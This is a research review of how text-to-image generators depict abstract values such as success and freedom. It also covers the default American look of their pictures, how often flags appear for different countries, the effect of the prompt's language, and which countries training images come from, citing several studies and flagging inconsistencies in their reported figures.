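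A vision-language model described every picture under five headings: the people's age and gender, their appearance, the objects, the setting and the action. A program converted these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 121 clusters of similar scenes. The researchers call each cluster a visual prototype, meaning a combination of subject, action, objects and setting that recurs across images. A language model labelled each prototype, for example "an adult man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office", and grouped the prototypes into 56 broader situations, such as office work.

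Simply counting the prototypes that turn up for a value would be misleading, because one stray picture would count as much as forty similar ones. The study instead uses an effective number:

N = 1 / Σ π²

Here π is the share of a model's pictures that fall into each prototype. If 50 pictures divide evenly between two prototypes, N is 1/(0.5² + 0.5²), which is 2. If 40 show an office, five show a stage and five show a library, N is 1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5, even though three prototypes appear. The sum in the formula is also the chance that two pictures drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same prototype.

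For positive prompts, N averaged 4.69 prototypes out of a possible 50. Grouping the prototypes into situations lowered the average to 3.50, so part of the apparent variety came from changes of gender, clothing or composition within the same kind of scene. This resembles pseudo-diversity, found here by a separate method. Negative prompts produced slightly more variety, averaging 5.37 prototypes. For positive prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 7.64 prototypes, while the other three models averaged between 3.30 and 4.14.

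These figures depend on how finely the program clusters the pictures, since finer clusters would raise N for every value. Comparisons within the study are more reliable. When De Rosa Palmini and colleagues replaced the model that described the pictures with each of two others, the ranking of models and values barely changed (correlations of 0.95 and 0.90).

Pictures of success were among the least varied. A suited man at a desk made up 62.8% of them, and all 50 of FLUX.2's fell into a single prototype. Pictures of pleasure mostly showed women in swimwear on a beach, lounging in a silk robe with wine, or drinking cocktails by the sea. Work clothes such as aprons and lab coats appeared in only 1.7% of positive pictures. Pictures of failure tended to show poverty, with men among ruins or in tattered clothing.

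People were alone in 89% of the positive pictures. The wording "a successful person" encourages this, so the researchers also tried "an image representing success" and equivalent prompts for the other values. In that comparison, solitary figures fell from 90.4% to 78.4%, and groups rose only from 6.7% to 7.7%. The settings and activities stayed much the same. So the wording accounts for some of the solitude but apparently not most of it.

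Qwen-Image appears in both studies. Its three pictures per concept in ACVA-Bench looked more varied than any other model's, but its pictures in the values study were among the least varied. The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed. Qwen-Image usually failed to express a bare abstract noun, and failed in various ways, but "a successful person" gave it something concrete to draw, and it drew that much the same way each time. If this explanation is right, neither study measures a fixed property of the model, and a result for "a free person" might not apply to "freedom".

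### How varied are people's own ideas?

To check whether people also think of only a few scenes for each value, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared the models with an existing survey covering 21 of the values. In it, 227 people in the UK and 214 in India described typical situations where a given value mattered to them. The researchers sorted these answers into situations in the same way as the pictures, and drew repeated samples of 50 answers to match the number of pictures.

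People's answers had an effective number of 15.20 situations on average, compared with 3.46 for the models. The models' average was lower for all 21 values. Freedom had the second-largest gap, with 19.26 for people and 3.08 for the models. For success, 70.2% of the models' pictures showed office work, while 5.3% of people's answers were about career advancement.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much narrower the models are. The 50 answers came from dozens of people with different lives, whereas the pictures came from 50 runs of one model on one prompt. The survey also asked each person for several situations, which encouraged varied answers. And describing when a value matters differs somewhat from choosing a picture that a stranger would recognise. Somebody might value freedom most when deciding how to bring up their children, but still draw a bird if asked to illustrate it. A fairer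 test would have 50 people each draw or choose one picture. Even so, the gap is more than four to one, so these effects could shrink it considerably without closing it.

Across the 21 values, the models' pictures covered 45 kinds of situation, close to the 52 in people's answers, but the models drew only a narrow range for each value. A model that always sets success in an office can also draw a family meal or a football match, and De Rosa Palmini and colleagues could broaden the output by supplying such scenes.

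The original survey found more variation among people within each country than between the UK and India. If that holds for freedom, there may be no single "British" or "Indian" picture of it for a generator to get right, and replacing one national default with another would still leave out most of what people in either country associate with it.

### A free spirit and a patriot

The values study's results for the value that Schwartz calls freedom appear to come from the prompt "a free-spirited person", which was paired with "a conventional person" as its opposite. The study had no prompt for freedom itself. The most common prototype, a woman sitting, accounted for 40.3% of the pictures. Women appeared more often for freedom than for most values. The effective number was 4.35 for prototypes and 2.85 for situations, both somewhat below the average for positive prompts.

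"Free-spirited" describes an unconventional temperament. It has little to do with voting, a free press or release from prison, the senses of freedom that flags usually accompany. A generator could strongly associate political liberty with the United States and still draw a free spirit as a woman sitting by herself, so the absence of national symbols from this result is weak evidence against that association.

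The models seem to have treated other political ideals the same way. Schwartz's list includes a world at peace, which he defines as freedom from war and conflict. The study's nearest prompt is "a peaceful person", and the most common picture for this value was a man meditating on a mountain with a yoga mat. The nearest prompt for social justice is "a just person", and the most common picture was a man in armour fighting with a sword in a city. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues chose the person-centred wording because a bare noun might have produced objects or abstract imagery instead of human scenes. That was sensible for studying social life, but it steers the models away from pictures in which a symbol such as a flag stands for an idea.

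The prompt "A patriotic person" appears to correspond to the value of national security. For that value, 47.6% of the pictures fell into a prototype labelled as a man in military camouflage and a helmet, standing with a rifle. The label does not identify the army or mention a flag, although one would expect flags from this prompt.

The pictures may still have contained flags. The program sorted the pictures for all values together, so a patriot with a rifle was grouped with any other soldiers the models had drawn, and the label describes what the whole cluster had in common in at most 15 words. It could easily leave out a small flag on a sleeve or a large one in the background. The result does suggest that the models often represent patriotism with soldiers, though a volunteer, a voter or a football supporter could be patriotic too.

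Culturally specific markers did appear in a few cases. Gemini's pictures of a person who respects tradition repeatedly showed a woman in a kimono in a garden. For equality, the most common prototype across the models was a woman holding an LGBTQ protest sign in the street, which made up 39.6% of the pictures. So a generator can tie a value to one country's dress or to a particular political cause even when the prompt mentions neither, and the connection isn't always to America. But the kimono is only an example, and the study gives no count of how often the pictures for each value contained Japanese, American or other national markers.

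### Ideologies with faces

Democracy comes closer to the political sense of freedom, and one earlier study used a related word, "democratic", in its prompts. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated over 16,000 pictures on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1, and collected 8,000 from Google Image Search for comparison. Their prompts for ideologies read "a photo of a … person", with the blank filled by words such as democratic, republican, fascist, communist and terrorist. Human labellers recorded each person's apparent gender, race, age and body type.

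Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew every Republican and fascist as white, while its communists were 52% East Asian, 26% Black and 20% white. The newer Flux-1 drew 90% of communists and all Democrats, Republicans and fascists as white, so the association between communism and East Asia largely disappeared. It also gave many of them heavier bodies, with labellers classing 90% of its communists and all of its Republicans as overweight.

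The paper's text and tables do not match in places. According to the text, over 90% of the "terrorist" pictures from both models showed people of Middle Eastern appearance, but the tables give 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67% for Flux-1. The text also describes "democratic" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the exception to a male majority, but the table gives 66% men. The broad pattern holds, since even 67% is a strong and harmful stereotype, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

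Another difficulty is that "democratic" in the prompt could mean a supporter of democracy or a member of the US Democratic Party, and the results appear under "Democrat". "Republican" also has meanings in France and Ireland that are unconnected with the American party. A white man in a suit might fit any of these meanings. A party badge or national flag would help show which meaning applied, but the labellers recorded only the people. They also excluded abstract pictures, which may have removed images that represented an ideology purely through symbols.

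The study does look at symbols for religion. With neutral prompts such as "a place of worship", about 83% of the pictures had Christian associations. This is the closest result here to a measurement of whose symbols stand for a general idea, and it shows that pictures can lean strongly towards one tradition when the prompt names none. Porikli and Porikli also labelled the setting of some pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 placed 99% of its pleasant or prosperous places in the West, compared with about 62% of the Google results for the same prompts. All of its weddings had Western settings, though not necessarily American ones.

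### Why the flag question stays open

The two 2026 studies are good evidence that recent generators use few symbols or scenes for each ideal. The result held whether the prompts were bare nouns or descriptions of people, and in samples of three and of 50 pictures. The evidence for GPT-Image-2 is weaker because only the study with three pictures per concept included it.

Neither study measures which countries' symbols appear. ACVA-Bench bases its questions on the concept's definition, so a picture of a released bird could score the same with an American flag behind it as with an empty sky. The description of the picture's central metaphor might also omit the flag. In the values study, the description of objects could include the word "flag", but the instructions don't include naming its country. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand, 17 were less detailed than they could have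 been, usually because they omitted secondary objects or gave only a general setting. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues list geographic context and finer cultural variation as future work.

A national association would matter more in a generator that draws freedom in only one or two ways. If a generator draws it in twenty ways and one of them is an American flag, most users will never see the flag. But if GPT-Image-2 repeated the flag as often as it seems to repeat birds, nearly every picture of freedom would include one.

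*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) examines whether image generators represent some countries with political symbols, such as flags, and others with cultural ones. It treats a flag as a sign of sovereignty, so a country shown only through costumes and temples appears as a curiosity rather than a political power. This could be relevant to freedom if generators use flags more readily for the United States than for other countries, but a prompt that names a country can't show which country a model would add by itself.

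Lyu and colleagues used neutral prompts in several languages, which comes closer to testing whether models associate ideals with particular national flags. But their results show which values a scene leans towards rather than which country's symbols models draw for an ideal. A direct test would give current models the words "freedom", "liberty" and "democracy" and record the nationality of every flag and monument they draw.

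## Which country do generators fall back on, and does the prompt's language change it?

Researchers know much more about which country image generators fall back on for ordinary subjects, such as houses and weddings, than for ideals such as freedom. When an English prompt names no country, the pictures tend to look American, or at least more American than Kenyan or Chinese. Writing the prompt in another language can change which country the pictures suggest, but often only by adding a cliché, such as a snowy forest for Finnish.

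### Ten common nouns and raters in 27 countries

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Basu, Babu and Pruthi tested two generators from 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They took the most frequent nouns from a large collection of web captions and dropped those for things that look alike everywhere, such as "sky". The ten they kept were city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Half of the prompts named no country, as in "high definition image of a house", and half named the country of the person rating the images, as in "high definition image of a typical house in Japan".

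The 540 participants, who came from 27 countries, each rated 80 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected the participant's surroundings. A country's geographical representativeness score is the average of its participants' ratings over all the nouns and both generators.

| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
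| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Naming the United States in the prompt hardly changed American raters' scores, as one would expect if the generators were already drawing American scenes. Scores from raters in Japan and Greece rose a lot when the prompt named their country. Americans don't seem to have been more generous raters, because their score for pictures from prompts that named their country is close to the average. The prompts that named a country also included the word "typical", which may account for some of the gain, but every country's prompts included it.

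For DALL-E 2 alone, India scored higher than the United States (3.44 against 3.24), though the margins of error overlap. Across the 27 countries, scores correlated with population (0.64) but not with income per person (−0.03). Basu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain many pictures from populous countries. If so, the default isn't simply Western. Germany and Australia both scored 2.26, well below India.

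The paper doesn't give separate scores for flags, which would have been the most useful here. It reports only that raters from the same country agreed most often about flags, with 81% choosing the same rating, compared with 41% for kitchens, probably because people can tell at once whether a flag is theirs. Flags could therefore have had a large effect on the totals. If every flag drawn from a prompt that named no country had been American, Americans would presumably have rated flags 5 and everybody else 1. Since flags were one of ten nouns, that would have put the American average 0.4 points ahead. The actual lead over the 27-country average was 0.96, so other subjects must have contributed as well. Houses were one of them, since DALL-E 2's scored 3.95 among raters in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere.

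The sample was mostly European. Basu and colleagues tried to recruit participants in 88 countries but got fewer than five responses from several, including Kenya and Nigeria. China isn't among the 27 countries included in the study.

### The default in newer models

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on five open models from 2024 and 2025, including three made in China. They wrote prompts for 36 subjects, from houses and snacks to soldiers and presidents, in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Each prompt had three versions, one with the word "traditional" ("Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic"), one with "modern" and one with neither. Another set of prompts named no country.

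To compare the sets, they sorted each model's pictures into clusters by their CLIP embeddings and recorded what share of each country's pictures fell into each cluster. If p and q are the shares for two countries, their proximity is

h = 2 · cos(p, q) · [1 − JSD(p, q)] / ( cos(p, q) + 1 − JSD(p, q) )

Here cos is cosine similarity and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two countries have identical shares and grows as their shares differ more. Identical shares give a proximity of 1.

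Averaged over the five models, the closest pair was the United States and prompts that named no country, at 0.892. China and Korea came next at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the order means little. Pictures from prompts that named no country seem to have resembled American ones about as much as Chinese pictures resembled Korean ones.

Two countries with a proximity of 0.892 can still differ. If all the pictures fell into two clusters, a country with an even split and one with an 80–20 split would have a proximity of about 0.9. Every set also covered the same 36 subjects, which makes them all somewhat alike. Before clustering, Seo and colleagues reduced each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two, so the score reflects the broad look of a picture and would probably not be affected by a flag in the background.

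The extended version of *Exposing Blindspots* also reports how traditional or modern each model's pictures look on average. Each picture's score is its embedding's similarity to a traditional reference minus its similarity to a modern one, so a negative score means the picture looks more modern than traditional.

| Model | Where its developer is based | No country named | United States | China | Other four countries |
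|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | UK | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Germany | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| HiDream-I1-Dev | China | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | China | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| NextStep-1-Large | China | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

In all five models, only the pictures from prompts that named the United States or no country leaned clearly towards a modern look. When the prompt was in English and named no country, even the Chinese-made models gave their pictures the same modern look as their American ones, which their pictures of China lacked. A modern look doesn't identify a country by itself, since Seoul is as modern as Chicago, but the pattern suggests that naming China, India or Nigeria adds traditional detail that the model otherwise leaves out, while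 naming the United States doesn't.

The study included no European country, nor Canada or Australia, so a broadly Western default could have produced much the same results. Basu and colleagues' ratings point more specifically to the United States, because British and German raters found the default pictures much less familiar than Americans did, but those ratings are for generators from 2022. For newer models, the evidence supports a default closer to the United States than to five Asian and African countries, but nobody has shown that it is closer to the United States than to Canada or Britain.

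### Which people a model treats as American

An American default may also affect who appears in the picture. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP, SLIP and BLIP, three models that connect pictures with text. They used the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of people who identify as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White.

In one test, BLIP answered the question "Is this person an American?" about each portrait. It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latina/o people and 3% of Asian people. A face doesn't show anyone's nationality, so the answers can only reflect associations the model learned. When asked which state the person lived in, BLIP answered "China" for 53% of Asian people. Its captions mentioned race for up to 36% of Asian people and up to 18% of Black people, but never for White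 people.

Wolfe and Caliskan also adapted a test that psychologists use on people. It compares how close two groups of faces are to two groups of words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation to give an effect size. All three models placed White faces closer than Asian faces to words such as "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "other", with effect sizes above 0.4. White faces were also closer to words for patriotism and for being born in America, but further from words for treating all races equally, so the models didn't associate White people with everything good about America.

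The last test used VQGAN guided by CLIP, the same kind of generator that produced the flags in 2021. It started from a portrait instead of random noise and altered it to fit the prompt "an American person". For portraits of Black people, a patch of the forehead became 35% brighter within 80 steps. The word "person" may have caused some of this. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), a companion study by the same researchers, gave CLIP a choice of labels. CLIP chose "a photo of a person" for 47.9% of White people and for 5% or less of every other group, for whom it preferred a label that named their race or ethnicity.

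Linguists call a form "unmarked" when speakers use it unless they have a reason to specify something else. In these models, White seems to be the unmarked race, much as the United States is the unmarked country in revised prompts. This default could have affected images from generators that relied on CLIP, for example by making a crowd celebrating freedom mostly White. But the portraits contain no flags or monuments, so these results don't show which symbols a generator would use.

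### Naming a country brings out flags for some countries only

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) combined 11 subjects, such as women, students, cities and festivals, with 12 countries in prompts like "women in China". GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana each generated one picture per prompt, 396 in total. All three generators come from American companies and all the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show how a Chinese-made generator would respond or whether prompts in Chinese would change the results.

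Four vision-language models scored each picture, and two human experts checked 67 of them, with good agreement. The scale for flags runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: no flag.
- 1: a flag pattern on clothing or decorations.
- 2: a small or distant flag.
- 3: a large flag, for example on a building.
- 4: a flag as the centre of attention.

The American pictures had an average flag score of 2.13, so more than half of them must have had some kind of flag, even if every flag scored the maximum. The British average was 1.84. Australia (0.67) and Brazil (0.60) came next, followed by France (0.32) and Germany (0.20). China and Japan averaged 0.02, and Egypt had no flags at all. American and British flags appeared even when the prompt was about a group of people, such as children or students.

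Zhao and Liu call this "English-language centrism", because the two countries that stand out are English-speaking. They set out to compare Western and non-Western countries and grouped the United States with Britain only after seeing the results. The p-value for that grouping (below 0.001) therefore overstates the evidence. The explanation also fits Australia poorly. Still, a gap between 2.13 and 0.02 is too large to dismiss, and it appears in the flag scores however one groups the countries.

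The other measure, of sovereignty symbols, is less reliable. A picture scores 1 if it contains any sign of state power, such as a flag, national emblem, government building or political monument, and 0 otherwise. The coding rules count the Statue of Liberty, Big Ben and Tiananmen as political, but the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal as cultural. A generator that drew each country's best-known landmark would therefore give America a political symbol and France a cultural one.

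The published totals also conflict. Zhao and Liu report sovereignty symbols in 64% of Western pictures and 23% of the others. They also combine the scores into an index:

PSI = 0.4 · F/4 + 0.3 · S + 0.3 · P/P_max

where F is the flag score, S is the sovereignty score, P is the number of political symbols and P_max is the highest such number in any picture. Western countries averaged 0.225 on the index and 1.03 on the flag scale. The flag term contributes 0.103, which leaves 0.122 for the other two terms together, so S can't have averaged more than about 0.41. The same calculation gives at most about 11% for the non-Western countries. The direction of the difference survives, but the percentages are too high by at least half.

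Festivals showed the widest contrast. Pictures of Western festivals averaged 3.13 political symbols, compared with 0.18 for non-Western ones. Pictures of non-Western festivals had more cultural symbols, such as traditional dress and lanterns (6.80 against 4.38). The statistical tests for festivals use 144 data points, although the design yields only 36 festival pictures. Four models scored each picture, so the analysis may have counted every picture four times. That would make the results look more certain than they are, but it wouldn't change the averages.

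These results make it harder to detect national associations by counting flags. If a generator associated freedom equally with France and the United States, the American association would probably appear as a flag and the French one as a café or a street, so a flag count would record only the American one. The count could also exaggerate how strongly a generator associates freedom with the United States, because the generator draws American scenes with flags in them.

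Seo and colleagues found a related pattern in image editing. They prompted two editing models to "transform this image into" a given country's style. The models often turned photographs into drawings or paintings for other countries, but kept American versions photorealistic. They also tended to signal a country by overlaying flags or changing colours, while leaving the buildings, objects and people largely unchanged. The researchers based these observations on their own assessment of examples and did not count cases. The pattern fits the idea that the models treat an American look as the default for photographs and other countries as styles to apply.

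In another experiment, the editors were told five times in a row to make a picture represent a subject in a given country. Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, rated the results for image quality and cultural accuracy. With four of the five editors, ratings fell by 62% to 69% for American pictures and by 63% to 70% for Nigerian ones. Pictures of the default country, the United States, suffered as badly as the others, which suggests a general loss of quality more than a cultural bias. An automatic measure of how well the picture matched its prompt changed by about 5% at most, in either direction, so it did not detect the damage.

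Naming a place can also change how prosperous it looks. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared pictures of an African man next to a house with pictures of an American man next to a house. The African man's house was in much worse condition. When the prompt included both men, the house looked more like the American's. A user who names another country to avoid the American default may therefore get a stereotype of that country.

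### Writing the prompt in another language

A user could also write the prompt in their own language without naming a country. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six generators and ten languages. The researchers drew on surveys of values around the world to choose 200 cultural concepts, such as God, wedding, war and teacher, and grouped them into domains such as religion and security. They put the concepts into prompts and described the pictures using eight cultural dimensions they had defined, which are scales such as modern to ancient or individualist to collectivist.

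They wrote each prompt in several ways, shown here for "food" and Russian:

| Type of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| English | a photo of food |
| Fully translated | фото еда |
| Only the concept translated | a photo of еда |
| English with a nationality | a photo of Russian food |
| English with random letters | a photo of food йкуаскымдо |

Ventura and colleagues used a vision-language model, BLIP-2, to identify the pictures' country of origin, taking the majority answer for each set of four. Pictures from Russian and Hindi prompts were the easiest to identify, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.69 out of 1, while those from English and Spanish prompts scored below 0.3. Pictures from English prompts therefore often had no national character that BLIP-2 could recognise, which seems at odds with an American default. Ventura and colleagues suggest that English captions accompany so many kinds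 of pictures that the language itself carries little cultural information, and that American culture is so widespread that its traits no longer stand out. For example, a kitchen can look familiar to an American rater without containing anything that identifies it as American.

BLIP-2's judgements are also imperfect, and its predecessor identified only 3% of Asian people as American. When Ventura and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set, BLIP-2 scored 45% on average and the stronger GPT-4 Vision scored 69%. Fifteen annotators judged 1,728 pictures from prompts in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Their majority choice matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time, though they agreed with each other only moderately.

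Much of the effect doesn't depend on translation. Adding random Russian letters after an English prompt could make the picture look Russian, and in one example a single added letter changed how a king looked. These results agree with the experiments that replaced Latin letters with look-alikes.

The generators differed according to how their text encoders learned languages. Stable Diffusion's encoder met languages other than English only incidentally in its training data. AltDiffusion, from a research institute in Beijing, uses an encoder trained to place words with the same meaning close together across languages. Ventura and colleagues used CLIP to compare pictures with a label for each culture. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the closest label was correct in all ten languages, both with translated concepts and with a nationality in English. For AltDiffusion, it was correct 50% of the time with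 one of these prompt types and 80% with the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. With translated concepts, all the pictures AltDiffusion got wrong looked American or German.

This is the most direct evidence about what happens to the default when a model understands other languages well. If the encoder gives the Russian and English words for "food" nearly the same embedding, the Russian word loses its association with Russian kitchens, and the generator draws what it would have drawn for the English word. If the embeddings are further apart, the generator draws Russian scenery. But the result comes from at most five languages in one old model, and it relies on CLIP to judge the images. Basu and colleagues found that when people chose which of two pictures better reflected their country, CLIP chose the same one only 52.4% of the time, hardly better than chance.

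The prompt's language also affected how traditional the pictures looked. To place a set of pictures on a dimension, Ventura and colleagues labelled them with BLIP-2 and subtracted the share at one end from the share at the other. If BLIP-2 labelled 60% of the pictures modern and 30% ancient, the score was 0.3. Pictures from Hindi, Arabic and Greek prompts tended to look ancient, and those from English and Russian prompts modern. Hindi, Chinese and Arabic prompts also produced more traditional pictures and ones that BLIP-2 rated as kinder. The kindness finding is weak, because BLIP-2 matched the human annotators on kindness for only 60.6% of pictures, compared with 74.8% on modern versus ancient. Switching from English to Arabic may therefore set the scene in the past as well as change the country.

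### When the language overrides the words

The language of a prompt can override a nationality that the prompt states. For example, a user who asks in Japanese for "a German person" might get somebody who looks Japanese. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, call this "surface over semantics", meaning that the generator follows the form of the text rather than its meaning.

They wrote prompts for 171 nationalities and other cultural identities, using three wordings and the words "person", "woman" and "man", and native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages. Seven generators each drew every prompt once, for a total of about 150,000 pictures. For a picture with embedding e, from a prompt that names identity c in language l, the score is

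SoS = cos(sem_c, e) − cos(sur_l, e)

Here sem_c is the average embedding of all pictures for that identity, in any language, and sur_l is the average for all pictures from that language, whatever the identity. A negative score means the picture looks more like a typical picture from that language than a typical picture of that identity. For example, the picture of the German person drawn from a Japanese prompt would score negative if it were closer to the average "Japanese prompt" picture than to the average "German" one.

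Six of the seven models had negative averages, with Stable Diffusion XL the lowest at −0.048. Kandinsky 3, a Russian model built for Russian and English, was near zero at −0.007. The seventh, AltDiffusion, averaged 0.05. Zero doesn't necessarily mean that language and meaning have equal influence, because the two averages come from different numbers and mixtures of pictures, so the differences between models are more informative than the sign.

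Three annotators, from Germany, India and China, checked the score on 450 pictures. For each picture, they chose among the identity in the prompt, the culture of the prompt's language and three random alternatives. The score matched their majority choice 74.0% of the time, or 79.1% when Holtermann and colleagues left out English. The score is therefore less reliable for English, the language that matters most when testing for an American default.

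AltDiffusion's exceptions were Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, where it followed the language more than the meaning. Its developers hadn't included these languages in its explicit language training. In two other models, Holtermann and colleagues made pictures from the output of successive layers of the text encoder. The language's influence generally grew in the later layers, so the encoder tends to strengthen it. These findings and those of Ventura and colleagues suggest that a generator relies most on a language's national associations when it interprets that language least accurately.

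The pictures were often clichés. Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests. Over 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". More than 16% of the descriptions of AltDiffusion's pictures from Hindi prompts mentioned a sari, whatever nationality the prompt named. Some associations were stranger. "Blood" appeared in the descriptions of about a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts, and Kandinsky 3 often added butterflies or a dreamlike atmosphere when prompted in languages it hadn't learned.

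Holtermann and colleagues also compared these descriptions with a published list of visual stereotypes. FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the Chinese entries. The only Finnish entry was "sauna", which no model's pictures from Finnish prompts covered, and the list left out the forests. A test that checks only for expected symbols can miss a strong association this way.

The main experiment covered only people, but a smaller one with houses, in seven languages, gave very similar scores (a correlation of 0.88), so the effect isn't limited to faces and clothing. Neither experiment tested abstract ideas, and every prompt in the main one named an identity. The results are therefore strong evidence that the prompt's language can affect an image despite an explicit instruction, but only indirect evidence of its effect when the prompt doesn't specify a country.

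### Does a Chinese-made model or another language remove the American default?

Using a Chinese-made model makes little difference if the prompt is in English. HiDream, Qwen-Image and NextStep showed the same modern, American-looking default as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and their pictures of China looked more traditional than their default ones. One likely reason is that developers everywhere train on large amounts of English web data, though Seo and colleagues didn't examine the models' training data.

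Prompting in another language can move a generator away from the American default, but the effect depends on how well the text encoder handles that language. A poor encoder tends to replace the default with often stereotyped scenery from places where people speak the language. A better one can bring the default back, as in AltDiffusion, whose pictures looked American or German. Better language support could therefore make a generator more accurate when someone asks in Hindi for a German person, but also make its pictures more American when someone asks in Hindi for a wedding and expects an Indian one.

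The obvious test would be to give a current Chinese-made generator a Chinese prompt that names no country, but none of these studies did so. The Chinese word for freedom, *ziyou*, might produce the same birds or flags as the English word if the encoder treats the two as equivalent. It might instead produce red lanterns and a misty mountain, which would link freedom to China as superficially as the Stars and Stripes links it to America.

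## Does the skew come from the training data or from steps added later?

Both the training data and later steps seem to contribute. Public training sets contain far more pictures from the United States than from most other countries, and some of the filters developers apply to them increase the share of Western material. In many commercial products, a language model also rewrites the user's prompt before the image model draws it, and can add national clichés. The training-data explanation is still an inference for the link between freedom and American flags, because nobody seems to have published a count of the pictures that accompany the word "freedom".

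### Which countries the training pictures come from

Most public training collections pair pictures from websites with their alt text, the short description that site owners write for blind visitors and search engines. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used these captions to estimate which countries the pictures come from. They studied Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. For each of 20 common subjects, including house, kitchen, beach and flag, they sampled up to a million English captions per collection. A language model then matched any place name in a caption to a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the model named were right, and it found 93% of those it should have.

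The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In comparisons with real-world figures for eight subjects, such as numbers of households and lengths of coastline, the United States was consistently overrepresented.

A country's share of the captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) but only weakly with its population (0.26 in Re-LAION). In the 2023 survey, raters in India found generated pictures nearly as familiar as Americans did. The caption counts give little support to the suggested explanation that populous countries supply many training pictures.

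Captions in other languages refer to other parts of the world. The table gives each continent's share of the Re-LAION captions that name a place, averaged over the subjects.

| Language of captions | North America | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Spanish | 18.0% | 40.9% | 11.0% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
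| Greek | 20.2% | 47.4% | 21.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Japanese | 14.7% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 2.8% | 3.0% | 92.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

These differences help explain why a prompt in Hindi or Japanese can produce local scenery even when it names no country, and they also show how much an English-only collection leaves out.

Flags are the subject closest to the freedom example. Only 19.8% of Re-LAION's flag captions name no place, compared with 83.0% for kitchens, probably because people often say whose flag it is, as in "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag". North America, which includes Canada and Mexico, accounts for 47.5% of the flag captions that do name a place. The rest are spread unusually widely, with the 15 most common countries covering 65.8% of them, compared with 89.8% for houses. A generator that reproduced these proportions would draw American flags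 more often than any other kind, but more than half of its flags would belong to other countries.

The estimates exclude the 55.1% of Re-LAION captions that name no place, and nobody knows which countries those pictures come from. The figures also may not apply to most recent commercial models, because their developers don't disclose the training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data either, so nobody can directly check what caused the flags of 2021.

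### What English-only selection leaves out

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep only images with English captions. They trained several versions of SigLIP, a Google model that works much like CLIP, on 10 billion image-text pairs each. One version was trained only on pairs with English captions, and another on pairs from around the world, with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. Both therefore learned from English text and differed mainly in their images.

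The version trained on worldwide data correctly named 49.5% of a set of international landmarks, compared with 43.8% for the English-only version. Some of the English-only version's mistakes look like a Western default. It labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and a cathedral in São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. It was also worse at recognising household objects from poorer homes, with accuracy 32.5 percentage points lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. Training on worldwide data narrowed this gap to 27.4 points.

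On ImageNet, a standard test made up mostly of Western pictures, the English-only version scored 70.4% against 68.2%. Developers who choose their data by ImageNet scores would therefore tend to choose the English-only set, even if they don't intend to favour any country.

SigLIP recognises images but doesn't generate them, so these results are indirect evidence about image generators. They suggest that training on English-only data can lead a model to treat a Canadian tower as the typical tower. A generator might similarly learn to treat the American version of a flag or monument as typical, but the experiment didn't test this.

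### When CLIP chooses the next model's training data

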